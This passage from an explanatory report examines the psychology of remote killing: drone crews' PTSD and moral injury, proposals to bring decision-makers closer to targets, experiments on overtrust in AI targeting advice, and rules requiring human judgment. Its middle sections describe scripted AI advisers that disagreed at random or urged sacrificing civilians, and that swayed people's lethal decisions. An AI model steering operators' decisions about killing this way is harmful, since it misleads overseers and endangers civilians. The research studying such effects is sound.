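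Campo interviewed only people who had fired, so his sample leaves out anyone who had always held back. He was also an officer from the same community and wanted to show that its members understand what killing is. Even so, the 22 cases suggest that a person can hold back from thousands of kilometres away if they have a clear view and time to doubt.

### What it costs the crews

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness after a traumatic event, usually one that threatened the person's own life. Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, allowed or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs. It involves guilt and shame more than fear, so someone who kills from a safe place can still suffer it.

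Rates of PTSD among drone crews are fairly low. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) cites a study in which 4.3 per cent of US Air Force drone operators reported moderate to severe symptoms, a lower rate than among troops returning from deployment. Studies comparing drone pilots with other pilots have had mixed results. *Drone Personnel* (2017) cites a questionnaire study that found 5 per cent of 670 drone pilots at high risk of PTSD, against 1 per cent of 751 pilots of manned aircraft. It also cites a study of 709 drone pilots that used records of diagnoses and counselling and found no significant difference. The results may differ because pilots are franker on a questionnaire than with a doctor who can ground them.

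Results from other forces are broadly similar. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, tested 41 Israeli drone operators, whose average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the diagnostic cut-offs. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cite a rate of 8.2 per cent over two years among US Army drone operators, compared with 10 to 18 per cent among deployed combat troops. They caution that the diagnosis usually requires a direct threat, which may exclude seriously distressed drone operators. Some of the strain has little to do with killing. An Air Force study that Campo (2015) cites in a later article found that 14 to 26 per cent of crews were emotionally exhausted, mainly from shift work and long hours.

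Good figures for moral injury in drone crews are harder to find. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) questioned about 380 people for *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* but give no overall rate. They found that moral injury was most closely linked to events involving non-combatants and events for which people felt responsible. For comparison, *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* reports moral injury in 8 of 504 Swedish veterans (1.6 per cent) who had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment. The US defence act for 2026 orders a study of both conditions in drone crews, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

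Ukrainian drone pilots would be the most informative group to study. Many fly short-range attack drones through video headsets, as *Lessons Learned at the Interface of Medicine and Psychiatry* describes, and many work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them. Nobody seems to have published a PTSD rate for them, and the nearest figures come from wider groups. *Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD* reports that 67.4 per cent of Ukrainian soldiers interviewed in medical rehabilitation had PTSD or its complex form, but notes that they do not represent the whole army. A 2026 study of British and American volunteers in Ukraine, described in the University of Bath's *Volunteer UK and US fighters in Ukraine face hidden health crises*, also found high levels of probable PTSD and distress from moral injury. Many of those volunteers had fought in trenches and been injured, so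 their distress cannot be attributed to drones.

None of these rates measures restraint, because a pilot can suffer after every strike and still fire whenever ordered. The distress shows at most that the pilot still sees the target as a human being.

### When the machine does the killing

If watching and feeling responsible harm soldiers, handing the attack to an autonomous weapon might spare them. Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, has suggested that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if machines bore the burden of killing, though he worries about what would become of people who no longer carried it. Other scholars go further and argue that armies therefore have a duty to use such weapons.

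In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy lieutenant commander, disputes these writers' assumption that an operator will feel little connection to what the machine does. He expects soldiers to become "enmeshed" with the machines they work with, and so to feel the machines' killings as their own. The "centaur" of the title is a common image for a team of human and machine.

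Alexander bases part of his case on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool acting together form a new agent. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee with a stick gets a banana that neither could reach alone. Alexander applies this to a Marine and a rifle. Once the firing pin strikes, the Marine cannot control the bullet, which may hit someone who steps into its path, but the Marine still feels responsible for where it goes. A company commander likewise cannot control each Marine on patrol, yet carries a moral burden if one of them commits a crime. Alexander also draws on research about soldiers who treat their robots as companions, and on the idea of moral luck, which concerns how people judge themselves and others for outcomes partly outside their control.

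Alexander's argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of operators. The comparison with a commander is also imperfect, because the commander has trained those Marines and can expect them to recognise a crime. But Colon Rivera's results make the argument plausible, because if operators do feel responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, they are likely to suffer moral injury as a result.

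That feeling may come too late to restrain anyone. In the version of Milgram's experiment in which someone else operated the switch, volunteers carried on more readily than in any other version in the table. Operators of autonomous weapons might likewise show less restraint when they press "activate" and suffer more afterward.

### Fisher's volunteer

The most extreme proposal for closeness came from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, negotiation expert and former Second World War pilot. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981, he imagined a president discussing nuclear war in the language of codes and plans. He wrote that such jargon "holds what is involved at a distance" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2015). He called his remedy "quite simple" (quoted in Galchen, 2025, *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?*).

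An officer normally follows the president with the launch codes in a case. Fisher suggested putting the codes in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart, and having the volunteer carry a heavy butcher knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer by hand and cut out the capsule. In the text siawyoung reprints in *Roger Fisher on proxy murder*, the president has to tell the volunteer, "George, I'm sorry but tens of millions must die." Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that "He might never push the button."

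Nobody has tried the idea, but there is evidence for the problem Fisher described. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) presents fourteen online surveys about a war with Iran. Respondents chose between continuing the ground war, with expected losses of between zero and 40,000 American troops, and approving a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Many accepted 100,000 civilian deaths to prevent far fewer American deaths, according to *Risky Business*, a summary from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks. The summary attributes this partly to favouring one's own side and partly to "psychic numbing", in which people perceive mass death as a statistic.

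The knife may not improve the decision, however. Cushman and colleagues found that people's bodies reacted against violent movements even when they knew nobody would get hurt. This suggests that the president's revulsion at stabbing George would be about as strong before a justified launch as before an unjustified one. The Pentagon's objection therefore has some merit, because the knife would discourage every launch, justified or not. People who think no nuclear launch could be justified will count that as a success, but those who rely on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack will worry that an enemy might stop believing it. The knife would also do least to stop a president who didn't mind using it, and any launch would require killing an innocent person.

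### Live video for the people who approve

A milder proposal is to require whoever approves a strike to watch live video of the target first. Many approvers are not in the drone crew and may have only a summary and a map. On video, they might see a child come out of a farmhouse, or notice that men unloading a truck are carrying furniture.

Campo's 22 crew members, who held fire because of something they noticed, are the best evidence that what crews see on video can restrain them. The evidence that video makes killing *feel* different is weaker. High definition did not change how crews reacted, Milgram's volunteers mostly ignored cries from the next room, and Rutchick's students killed more over a video link.

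Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish, in *Making Decisions From a Distance* (2015), compared video with face-to-face meetings more directly, though in medicine. Volunteers advised a young woman, who was working with the researchers, on decisions such as choosing between a painful treatment whose effects almost always lasted and a painless one that might fail. People who define themselves through their relationships recommended riskier and more painful treatments over video than in person. Other people's advice did not depend on the medium. Video may therefore weaken sympathy most in people who would otherwise be the most sympathetic.

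A close view also does not restrain a pilot who intends to kill civilians. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Kherson, using drones with live video.

Live video is therefore worth requiring mainly for the information it gives. It takes time, because somebody has to watch long enough to notice things, and jamming can interrupt it. The video can also make viewers angry. Campo found the highest rate of emotional reactions in missions where friendly troops were in danger, and Blair and House, a drone pilot and a counsellor to drone crews, describe how watching someone you care about face danger differs from facing it yourself. An approver who has just watched comrades come under fire may be less patient with doubts about the truck. Experiments on machine advice suggest that software may also bias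 the viewer if it has already marked the truck as a target.

### Showing them the aftermath

Drone crews often see the results of a strike because they have to keep the camera on the target afterwards. *The War You Never Leave* describes them watching people on the ground carry away bleeding survivors or gather bodies into blankets. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Drones and the psyche* reports that operators often assess the damage themselves. The commander who approved the strike, the analyst who nominated the target and the lawyer who advised on it may not see any of this.

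Showing approvers the aftermath could teach them when their estimates were wrong, for example that nine people were in the farmhouse and not two. They might also learn to connect a signature on a form with injured people. James Blair's theory that children learn an aversion to violence by seeing their victims cry suggests that this is possible in principle. But nobody seems to have tested whether approvers who see the aftermath become more careful, and some might get used to it.

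The distress caused by such exposure is better established, since events involving non-combatants were among those most closely linked to moral injury in Colon Rivera and colleagues' survey. Support from leaders sometimes weakened that link. In Campo's interviews, crews from squadrons that did not usually socialise after a mission were more than three times as likely to report a negative emotional reaction to their first strike. An army that shows its staff the dead should therefore also give them time and company afterwards. Comrades may mostly help each other feel fine about a bad strike, so the discussion needs to cover whether the strike was right as well as how people feel.

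A written account of who died would correct a false estimate with much less burden than the footage, though it would convey the deaths less vividly. For an approver who decides on strikes every day, the correction may be more useful than the vividness.

### Posting decision-makers forward

The remaining proposal is to put the people who decide whether to attack near the fighting, where they share some of the danger. Sharing the danger should make them less casual about killing, and an officer nearby can talk to villagers or see that a house is inhabited.

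Milgram's results support keeping the killer near the target but not putting the killer in danger, because his volunteers were safe wherever they sat. In the American brigade that Warner and colleagues studied in Iraq, soldiers who had been through more combat were more likely to have mistreated civilians. Danger brings fear, grief and anger, and it makes hesitating riskier. A rifleman may die if he waits to be sure, while a Reaper pilot risks only losing the target. The 22 crew members who held fire were able to do so partly because nobody was shooting at them. But safety does not guarantee good behaviour either, as Ben Shalit found that Israeli support troops broke the rules more often than combat troops.

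Moving a commander forward also brings him closer to the soldiers who carry out his orders. In Milgram's laboratory, 62.5 per cent of volunteers obeyed when the experimenter was in the room, and 22.5 per cent obeyed after he left. A commander's presence at the front could therefore restrain a unit if he is scrupulous, or push it into killings its members would otherwise have avoided if he is angry.

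Forward posts also get people killed, and an officer in a trench usually sees less of the surrounding area than someone with three drone feeds. The case for forward posts is strongest where knowing the place matters more than seeing it from the air. For most strikes, a safe person with a clear view and permission to wait seems more likely to hold back than a frightened person near the target.

### Surrendering to a machine

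Closeness also gives the target a chance to influence the attacker. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and does not commit a hostile act or try to escape. This protection does little unless the attacker can notice the signal and respond to it.

People have surrendered to machines since at least 1991, when Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloth at a small unarmed drone launched from an American battleship. In 2022 Ukraine began publishing instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone by raising their hands and following it towards Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. By its account, one robot exploded at a dugout, and when another approached, the survivors held up a cardboard sign saying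 they wanted to surrender. Drones then led them to Ukrainian positions.

In all these cases someone was watching through a camera and chose to respond. Sparing a person this way still takes effort. Most drones cannot speak or seize a prisoner, their batteries run down, and the soldier's own side may fire on anyone who follows a drone. A pilot who accepts a surrender may lose both the drone and the target if the soldier runs.

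A soldier facing another person, even through a camera, can appeal to pity, to the law, or to the enemy's self-interest, since armies exchange living prisoners. He can also improvise, as the men with the cardboard did. But no one sees these appeals if the drone has lost its link and is guiding itself over the last few hundred metres. An autonomous weapon could respond only to signs its designers had prepared it to recognise, which may not include a hand-lettered piece of cardboard.

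Civilians also have to think about how they look from above. The Hospitalist describes research among Afghans in wartime, which found that people under constant surveillance and unpredictable strikes avoided gatherings and changed their daily routines so as not to look like a threat. They were guessing what a human watcher would find suspicious, and their own experience of people could help them do so. That experience would help much less if software made the judgement.

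## What a machine's recommendation does to the person deciding

Suppose an officer must decide whether to approve a strike on a truck beside a farmhouse. She has live video and time to watch it, and software has drawn a red square around the truck. The square may lead her to approve a strike she would have rejected from the video alone. Or it may leave her decision unchanged but make her feel less responsible for it, because a machine picked out the target before she looked.

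Psychologists call this effect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, against other available evidence. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, acting on wrong advice, and errors of omission, failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The officer commits an error of commission if she approves the strike because of the red square, although she can see men unloading furniture. She commits an error of omission if she doesn't look at the farmhouse windows because the software has marked nobody inside.

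People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Simply teaching officers to distrust software could therefore also get civilians killed.

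How responsible the officer feels depends on her sense of agency, the feeling that she causes an action and its effects. If the strike does not feel like her own doing, she may have less reason to hesitate over it.

### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer recorded which symbol they remembered and how confident they were. A robot partner agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

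The robot had told the volunteers that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. In reality it did not process the images, and it disagreed with the volunteers in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. To make the volunteers take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also warned that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that holding fire every time was not a safe choice.

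In the first experiment, with 135 students, the robot's disagreement led people to reverse 58.3 per cent of their identifications and 61.9 per cent of their decisions about whether to kill. When the robot agreed, they kept 98.8 per cent of their identifications, so the reversals did not come merely from answering twice. Accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent in their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. A second experiment, with 423 people online, found slightly larger effects. Disagreement reversed 66.7 per cent of decisions about killing, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

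The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot projected on a screen. In the online experiment, a plain device that showed its verdict in a text box changed 65.1 per cent of identifications, and a talking humanoid changed 67.9 per cent.

The fall in accuracy depended on how bad this adviser was. There were only two possible answers, so a robot that contradicts people who are right 72 per cent of the time will be wrong in most of those disagreements. A good adviser would have raised accuracy, and people who think an adviser is better than they are have a sensible reason to defer. The online volunteers did think so, rating the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own 2.85. Their mistake was to believe this without ever learning whether the robot was right.

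In both experiments, people who had first seen civilians were harder to sway than people who had first seen enemies. The robot could therefore persuade volunteers not to fire more easily than it could persuade them to fire, though it still had some influence in both directions. Holbrook and colleagues take this difference as a sign that people were reluctant even to simulate killing, which fits the bodily reactions that Cushman and colleagues measured before pretend violence.

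### Advice about whose lives to risk

Holbrook's task had a right answer, but many decisions in war depend on how to weigh one group's lives against another's. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on such decisions among 62 American military cadets. For three months the cadets took part in a command-and-control exercise with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

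At the end, each cadet had to choose among five options in an imaginary war. They could save all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths), save all the soldiers by sacrificing all the civilians (about four million), or choose one of three options that divided the deaths between the two groups. After the cadets had made a first choice, the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing civilians. The advice changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48 per cent).

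The adviser then recommended the opposite, keeping civilian deaths as low as possible, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended up where they had started. The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because someone kept asking. But after the first recommendation the median answer had moved a full step towards sacrificing civilians, which random wavering would not easily explain. A few sentences from a familiar adviser were enough to weaken many cadets' restraint towards civilians and then to strengthen it.

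In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets played drone operators and had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and an attack risked collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a cautious AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. If this also happens in real operations, whoever decides how cautious the software should be partly decides how cautious its operators will be, perhaps without giving them an order.

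### Labels that cadets seemed to ignore

An Australian Army study found no such influence. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues filmed actors approaching a group on a reconnaissance mission. Cadets played a gunner in a protected shelter 500 metres away, with orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. In each 20-second clip (approximately), the approaching person produced either a rifle or a camera in one set, and either a gun or a phone in another. Some clips carried a correct text label like those that recognition software produces, some carried an incorrect one, and others had none.

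The first round, with 54 cadets, showed no effect of the labels on whether they decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

According to the researchers' statistical model, a correct label did not measurably improve the cadets' decisions, even though they made many mistakes that a correct label could have prevented. Cadets often seem to have mistaken the camera, which had an unusual shape, for a weapon. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the model puts the chance of a correct decision at 93.7 per cent if the person held a rifle, but only 32.1 per cent if the person held the camera. About two-thirds of cadets would therefore have shot the person with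 the camera, and about four-fifths would have done so in the blurred clips.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the cadets as hesitant to shoot. They report that cadets in the clear round were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have fired. These figures are hard to reconcile with the results for the camera. They make more sense if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 per cent of the shots were right. On that reading, the cadets fired in about two-thirds of the clips, and nearly a third of their shots hit someone who held no weapon.

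### When people follow advice and when they ignore it

These results differ partly because the cadets in Australia could check the label by looking at the person's hands while it was on the screen. They said they also paid attention to body language and movement. Holbrook's volunteers had to rely on memory because the symbol had gone. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Tossell's dilemma did not involve a fact that participants could check.

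Good judgment of one's own also seems to help. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people of similar education from nine countries. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. They could then change their answers after hearing from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the others.

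Kahn and colleagues think military education and greater knowledge of AI may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. In practice rounds without advice, they got 77 per cent right, while the other group got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are nearly guessing have little reason to stick to their answer. Part of the cadets' resistance may therefore have come from skill at recognising aircraft, which would not help an officer with an unfamiliar kind of target.

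Seeing a machine make mistakes also affects how much people trust it. Many of the Australian cadets said that after noticing one wrong label they stopped trusting the rest, including the correct ones. Holbrook's volunteers never found out whether they or the machine had been right. An officer who approves strikes may be closer to their position, because it can take weeks to learn who was in a building, if anyone ever does. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. As software improves, its users may get less practice at catching its remaining mistakes.

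Time pressure could make people more dependent on advice, though the military evidence is thin. Some of the Australian cadets felt no urgency during the 20-second clips, and the researchers suspect this made them rely less on the labels. In Tatasciore and Loft's (2024) experiment on managing unmanned vehicles, people noticed wrong advice less often when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, expected to find the same among 36 Belgian cadets and officers. The participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes at the risk of harming civilians or infrastructure. They attacked in about 60 per cent of the morally difficult cases. The paper reports no effect of AI advice or time pressure on how often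 they attacked.

The Australian result is also less certain because few people took part. In the blurred round, 27 cadets each watched six clips with the camera or rifle, making about 160 decisions in total. In one comparison from that round, the model's estimate of correct decisions was 87.3 per cent with an incorrect label and 69.6 per cent with no label, but even this large difference was not statistically significant. Holbrook's two experiments included about 800 and 2,500 rounds in which the robot disagreed. The Australian study is good evidence that labels do not dominate cadets' decisions when they can see clearly, but it cannot rule out a moderate influence in poor light.

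The advice also took different forms. In the Australian study, a silent label showed what the software had supposedly detected. Holbrook's robot told volunteers that it disagreed and, if they didn't change their minds, objected again before they decided whether to fire. The red square around the truck resembles the Australian label, but a system that ranks the truck as the day's most urgent target and asks for approval is more like the robot.

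All these experiments used simulated stakes. Real deaths might make an officer check more carefully, but they might also make her more willing to rely on the machine, because following its recommendation offers some protection from guilt if the strike goes wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this second possibility moral buffering and recommend testing it. None of the experiments shows what happens when software gives no warning about people in a farmhouse, although such errors of omission may be at least as dangerous to civilians.

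In the two studies that compared machine advice with human advice, both had much the same effect. Tossell's cadets changed their answers about equally often for either, and the West Point cadets cared more about whether the adviser had been extensively tested than about whether it was human. Much of what looks like deference to machines may be ordinary deference to advice. Machines are still a particular concern because the same software can advise every officer in an army, so one error can affect many decisions at once. Officers who consult different analysts are less likely to all make the same mistake.

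### Feeling less responsible

Salatino's team measured responsibility as well as decisions. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes their first study, a pilot with 31 cadets at the Belgian Royal Military Academy. The cadets saw a radar-like grid with allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. If they left an enemy alone, five allies died. If they attacked, they killed the enemy but had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of also killing 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. Attacking was therefore better than holding fire when it had a 10 per cent chance of killing 20 allies, an average of two deaths, but worse when it had a 30 per cent chance of killing 30, an average of nine.

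The cadets worked with three levels of help. The first showed the distance between the enemy and the allies. The second added a risk gauge, and the third recommended for or against an attack based on the expected losses. At the end of each block, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The later experiment on time pressure used the same scale after every decision.

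| Experiment | Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Basic display | 84.1 |
| Pilot | Risk gauge | 71.7 |
| Pilot | Recommendation | 58.6 |
| Time pressure | Without AI | 75.2 |
| Time pressure | With AI | 69.1 |
| Time pressure | 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| Time pressure | 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

In the pilot, the risk gauge alone made people feel less responsible, even though it recommended nothing. The drop was much smaller in the later experiment, perhaps because of how the researchers asked. Someone looking back over a whole block is more likely to think about the machine's part in it than someone who has just pressed a button and seen the result. In the experiment with aggressive and cautious AI advisers, cadets reported feeling less responsible with either kind. A cautious machine might lead an operator to fire less, but it does not seem to keep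 the operator feeling as responsible.

A weaker feeling of responsibility did not clearly make the cadets more willing to attack. In the pilot, they attacked in 54 per cent of the difficult cases, and this share did not change significantly as the machine gave more help. The machine may still have influenced some decisions, because an adviser that recommends attack in some cases and restraint in others can change individual decisions without changing the total. The influence was visible in the experiment with aggressive and cautious AI, where the advice leaned one way throughout a block.

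*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* provides better evidence that people behave worse when they can share responsibility with a machine. Participants divided money between themselves and someone else and could choose to involve an AI. Those who involved it gave the other person less. Generous people were more likely to involve the AI than selfish people were, which suggests that it helped them escape the discomfort of keeping more for themselves. Giving away less money is very different from killing, but the result is a reason to worry about letting people choose when to consult the machine, because they might do so most when they want an excuse.

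### Agency under orders

People asked how responsible they feel may give the answer that makes them look good, so psychologists also use a measure based on the perception of time. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap. People judge the gap to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger. Researchers call this effect intentional binding and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

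*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) studied obedience using real electric shocks, unlike Milgram's fake ones. One volunteer could earn money by giving another a painful shock. In some rounds the volunteer chose freely, and in others an experimenter ordered them to give the shock or to refrain. Each key press also triggered a tone, and the volunteer estimated the time between the two. The 39 civilian students judged this gap to be longer when they followed orders, which suggests that they felt less agency over what they did. Among 38 junior officer cadets, orders made no difference, because their sense of agency was already weak when they chose freely.

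In a second study, 28 junior cadets and 27 privates showed the same pattern, while 30 senior officer cadets responded like the civilians. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which stresses personal responsibility, may strengthen the sense of agency. They checked whether cadets with a weak sense of agency had dropped out before their senior years, but the cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. Training is a promising explanation that still needs a direct test, because the studies compared different people instead of following the same cadets through training. The difference between senior and junior cadets when they chose freely was also not statistically significant.

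Giving orders weakens the sense of agency as well. In *Only giving orders*, an earlier study from Caspar's research, people who ordered someone else to give a shock felt less agency than people who chose and acted themselves. A commander and the soldier who carries out the order may therefore both feel less than fully responsible for the same act. Armies had this problem long before targeting software, so an officer who uses such software should not be compared with an imaginary officer who feels fully responsible for every death. The software may add to a loss of felt responsibility that the chain of command has already caused.

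The timing measure has given inconsistent results for machine advice. It showed a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult cases in the experiment with aggressive and cautious AI, but the pilot had found the reverse. In the pilot, the actual gap between key press and tone averaged 500 milliseconds, and cadets estimated it at about 381 milliseconds in difficult cases and 353 when an attack put no allies at risk. More help from the machine did not change these estimates, although it lowered the responsibility cadets reported. In an earlier flight simulator study, Berberian and colleagues found that more automation weakened agency on the timing measure as well. Stated responsibility and the perception of time may reflect different mental processes. So far, the evidence that machine advice makes people say they feel less responsible is much more consistent than the evidence that it changes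 the immediate experience of acting.

### Changing what the screen shows

One common proposal is to make officers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. Holbrook, Tossell and Kahn all did this in their experiments, and many people still changed their answers. The method may still have reduced deference, but none of the experiments compared it with showing the advice first. It also leaves a record of when someone changed their mind after seeing the recommendation, and an officer who expects to explain such a change may check more carefully before making it.

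Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further by requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or by showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. Nobody seems to have tested them on decisions to kill. An officer who has only four seconds to decide also cannot pause, so the measures depend on commanders being willing to let some targets go.

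Another approach is to make the evidence easier to check. A screen could show the original footage beside the red square, including the minutes before the software picked out the truck, and list what the software had no data on, such as the inside of the farmhouse. The Australian results suggest that people check for themselves when they have time and something to look at. Adding more explanation is less reliable, because research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

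For decisions that depend on values, Tossell and colleagues recommend showing the competing considerations at the same time. The cadets in their study changed their answer after hearing one argument, then changed it again after hearing the other. If the officer sees only how many soldiers the strike might save, her answer may depend on what the display's designer left out. Showing the likely number of dead in the farmhouse beside that figure would at least make her face both, but nobody has tested whether it would make her judgment more stable.

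Officers also need to know how good the software is. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. This is sensible if the description is true, but it means a manufacturer's exaggerated claims could get people killed. Training with real examples of the system's failures might be safer than a general assurance or warning, since the Australian cadets began distrusting everything after one visible mistake.

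The wording of a message can affect how people assign responsibility. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study by Petersen and Almor in which participants read about an AI that had caused harm. They assigned responsibility differently depending on whether the text said that "Dr. AI advised" something or that someone had used an AI system to produce the advice. People with experience of such systems were less sensitive to the wording. The participants were judging an accident, so the study doesn't show that an operator would act differently. But it is easy to write "image match: truck" on a screen instead of giving the software a name and presenting its output as an opinion.

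The number of choices on the screen has a larger effect on how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose one of six remedies. For some participants, the software greyed out actions it rated as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash. People who had only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with all six.

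This suggests that an army could let software remove clearly unlawful or dangerous options without making the officer feel like a bystander, as long as she still has a real choice. Faas and colleagues warn designers against tricking people into feeling responsible by adding a useless second option. Their participants could reject every action but rarely did, because rejection could not save the drone. Rejecting a strike, by contrast, spares the people at the target, but an officer may still treat it as a failure to act if the only alternative to "approve" is "reject". Buttons for waiting, asking for another camera angle or choosing a smaller weapon would give her other ways to hold back. People who work through recommendations all day, such as the Israeli officers who used the targeting system Lavender, may need such options most.

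Faas's results are also a problem for anyone who wants a human decision to provide both safety and responsibility. Removing options improved people's choices only when the software left them just one. That version of the screen prevented crashes best, but it also made people feel least responsible when a crash occurred.

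## Rules that require a human decision

Diplomats, armies and campaigners have put more effort into a rule that a human must decide to use force than into any other remedy. The effect of such a rule depends on when the person decides. An officer can look at a truck beside a farmhouse and approve an attack on it. She can also send out a drone in the morning with instructions to destroy any military truck on a certain road before noon, and find out afterwards what it hit. She decides to use force in both cases, but she decides about a particular truck only in the first. Nearly all the rules that states have adopted or seriously negotiated allow both.

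### The argument for deciding every time

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argued for the strictest version in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He starts from the right to life, which others may override only under limited conditions. Someone therefore has to determine before a killing that those conditions hold. Asaro thinks only a human can do this, because distinction and proportionality require interpreting a situation, much as a judge interprets a case. A machine can sort and measure, but it does not consider whether there is good reason to kill someone. He concludes that states and soldiers have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has found the killing legally and morally legitimate "in each and every case".

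Under this argument, the duty would forbid an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, and more civilians would then die. Defenders of the duty can reply that armies could get most of the benefit by using the same technology to advise soldiers. That is reasonable, but it relies on people using the advice well, and Holbrook's volunteers reversed most of their decisions about killing when a robot disagreed with them at random.

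It is harder to say what counts as a case. An artillery crew that shells a tree line has not considered each of the people in it, and few lawyers think this alone makes the shelling unlawful. If it is enough to consider the attack as a whole, the officer who sends a drone along a road until noon can claim to have done so. Otherwise, much ordinary warfare violates the duty. Asaro's position needs some limit on how much killing one decision can cover, and much of the negotiation in Geneva has been about such limits.

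### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Academic work from 2026 still cites the 2023 text.

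The directive permits weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" and sets conditions for developing them, although many people read that phrase as a promise to keep a human in the loop. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the quoted wording the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon. The United States explained to other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A commander can exercise the judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without judging each target.

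The directive's firmest requirement is that senior Pentagon officials approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent. Because these rules are department policy, the department can change them without asking Congress.

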